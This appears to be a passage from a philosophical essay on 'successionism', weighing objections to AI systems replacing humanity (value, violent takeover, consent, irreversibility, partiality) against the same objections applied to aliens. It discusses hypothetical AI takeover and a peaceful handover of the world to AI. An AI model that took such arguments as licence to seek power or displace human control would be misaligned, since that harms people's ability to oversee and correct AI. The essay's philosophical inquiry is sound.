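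The argument about value passes this test. AI systems might have no experiences, or might want things that aren't worth wanting, but we could raise the same doubts about any aliens. We might have less reason to worry about evolved aliens, but that would be because of the evidence about their minds. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, partly takes this view in "Should the Future Be Human?" (2024), which starts from the quarrel between Page and Musk. He wants the future to contain consciousness, separate individuals, and something like our art, curiosity and love, though he doesn't insist on human bodies. He thinks we can't assume that whatever outcompetes us will have these things.

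Alexander adds that he would still resist worthy successors who came to kill us. He imagines an alien fleet on its way to wipe out humanity and take the Earth, and thinks we could fight it even if the aliens had everything he values. His view combines a judgement about which futures are good with an objection to how one of them comes about. Neither part requires species loyalty, since a neutral observer could condemn the invasion too.

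Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, develops this objection further in a 2024 series of essays. He emphasises boundaries, the norms that let people with different values live side by side without invading one another's bodies and homes or taking their property. On this approach, we can object to a violent AI takeover without showing that the AI systems have worse values than ours, just as a neighbour who breaks into your house wrongs you even if his values are better than yours. Carlsmith also thinks that we should show decency towards beings whose values differ from ours, so boundaries may also limit what humans can do to AI systems.

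Boundaries protect living people well, but they don't reserve the future for humans. If AI systems left everyone on Earth alone and settled a thousand uninhabited star systems, they would cross no one's boundaries. Humans who had planned to settle there could object that the stars had been divided unfairly, just as they could if aliens had arrived first, but they couldn't claim every star in the galaxy.

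It is also hard to say whose consent a peaceful handover would need. Suppose 60% of people voted to let AI systems run the world. They have the right to hand over their own affairs, but it isn't clear that they have the right to hand over everyone else's. Most of the households in a town can't vote to sell the other households' homes. A few AI companies have much less authority to decide for everyone. The same limits would apply if the majority, or the companies, wanted to invite aliens to govern.

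The last of these objections is that replacement can't be undone. Suppose an AI future is equally likely to be worth 120 or 40, and the human future would be worth 100. Handing over now gives an average of 80. If we could wait until we knew which AI future to expect, we would hand over only in the good case, and the average would be (120 + 100) ÷ 2 = 110. Waiting is therefore worth up to 30 units more than handing over now, and up to 10 more than never handing over. The figures would be the same for aliens whose character we didn't yet know. This is a reason to wait, but not to rule out replacement forever. It no longer applies if we stop learning anything, and it is also a reason to avoid irreversible human choices, such as filling the galaxy with factory farms.

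In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published in September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination on the pace of progress and global cooperation. He wrote that AI systems had begun to contribute to their own improvement across the industry. His proposals also seem closer to concerns about safety and irreversibility than to species loyalty. A successionist who wanted worthy successors could support all three, since each could give people more time or better information before they lost control.

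### If the handover were peaceful, voluntary and equally good

Now suppose that none of these problems arises. We know that the AI systems are conscious and that their civilization would be as good as ours. Nobody dies early or loses a home, and everyone alive has a say and agrees. Over several centuries people have fewer and fewer children, and the AI systems look after the last people kindly.

| Objection to replacement | Would it apply to aliens? | Would it remain in this case? |
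|---|---|---|
| The successors may feel nothing or want worthless things | Yes, as far as the evidence about them is similar | No |
| They would kill or dispossess living people | Yes | No |
| People haven't agreed to it | Yes | No |
| It can't be undone | Yes | Hardly, if we are sure the future would be as good |
| They would abandon our projects and culture | Yes, and probably more strongly | Only if they didn't carry them on |
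| They aren't our own kind or our own line | Yes | Yes, for those who care about this |

One remaining objection is about whether our successors would carry on our projects, and AI systems could meet it by continuing our science and reading our books. The objection that they wouldn't be of our own kind or line can't be met this way. It is the only one that would make someone regret an otherwise unobjectionable handover, and it depends on partiality.

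Much depends on the word "voluntary" here, though. If people are really free to choose, anyone who wants human descendants can have children, and those children can choose too. Humanity would end only if, at some point, nobody wanted to continue it enough to have children. A couple who wanted a child would need only the freedom to have one and enough room to raise it. They wouldn't have to prove that humans are better than machines, or even that their preference is reasonable. One commenter on *Why I am not a successionist* worried that a society that admired enhancement might come to treat having an ordinary child as abuse. An impartialist can defend the couple's freedom against that society, provided that the child would have a good life.

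Defenders of partiality need a stronger claim if they want humanity to continue even after everyone has freely lost interest in continuing it. They would have to say that the last people *ought* to have children for humanity's sake, and that someone who preferred to leave the world to kind and happy machines would be letting the species down. A couple may be sad that their family name will die out without thinking that their daughter owes them a grandson. Someone can regret a peaceful end to humanity in much the same way, without thinking that anyone had a duty to prevent it, and would have as much reason for regret if the Earth went to equally kind aliens instead of machines.
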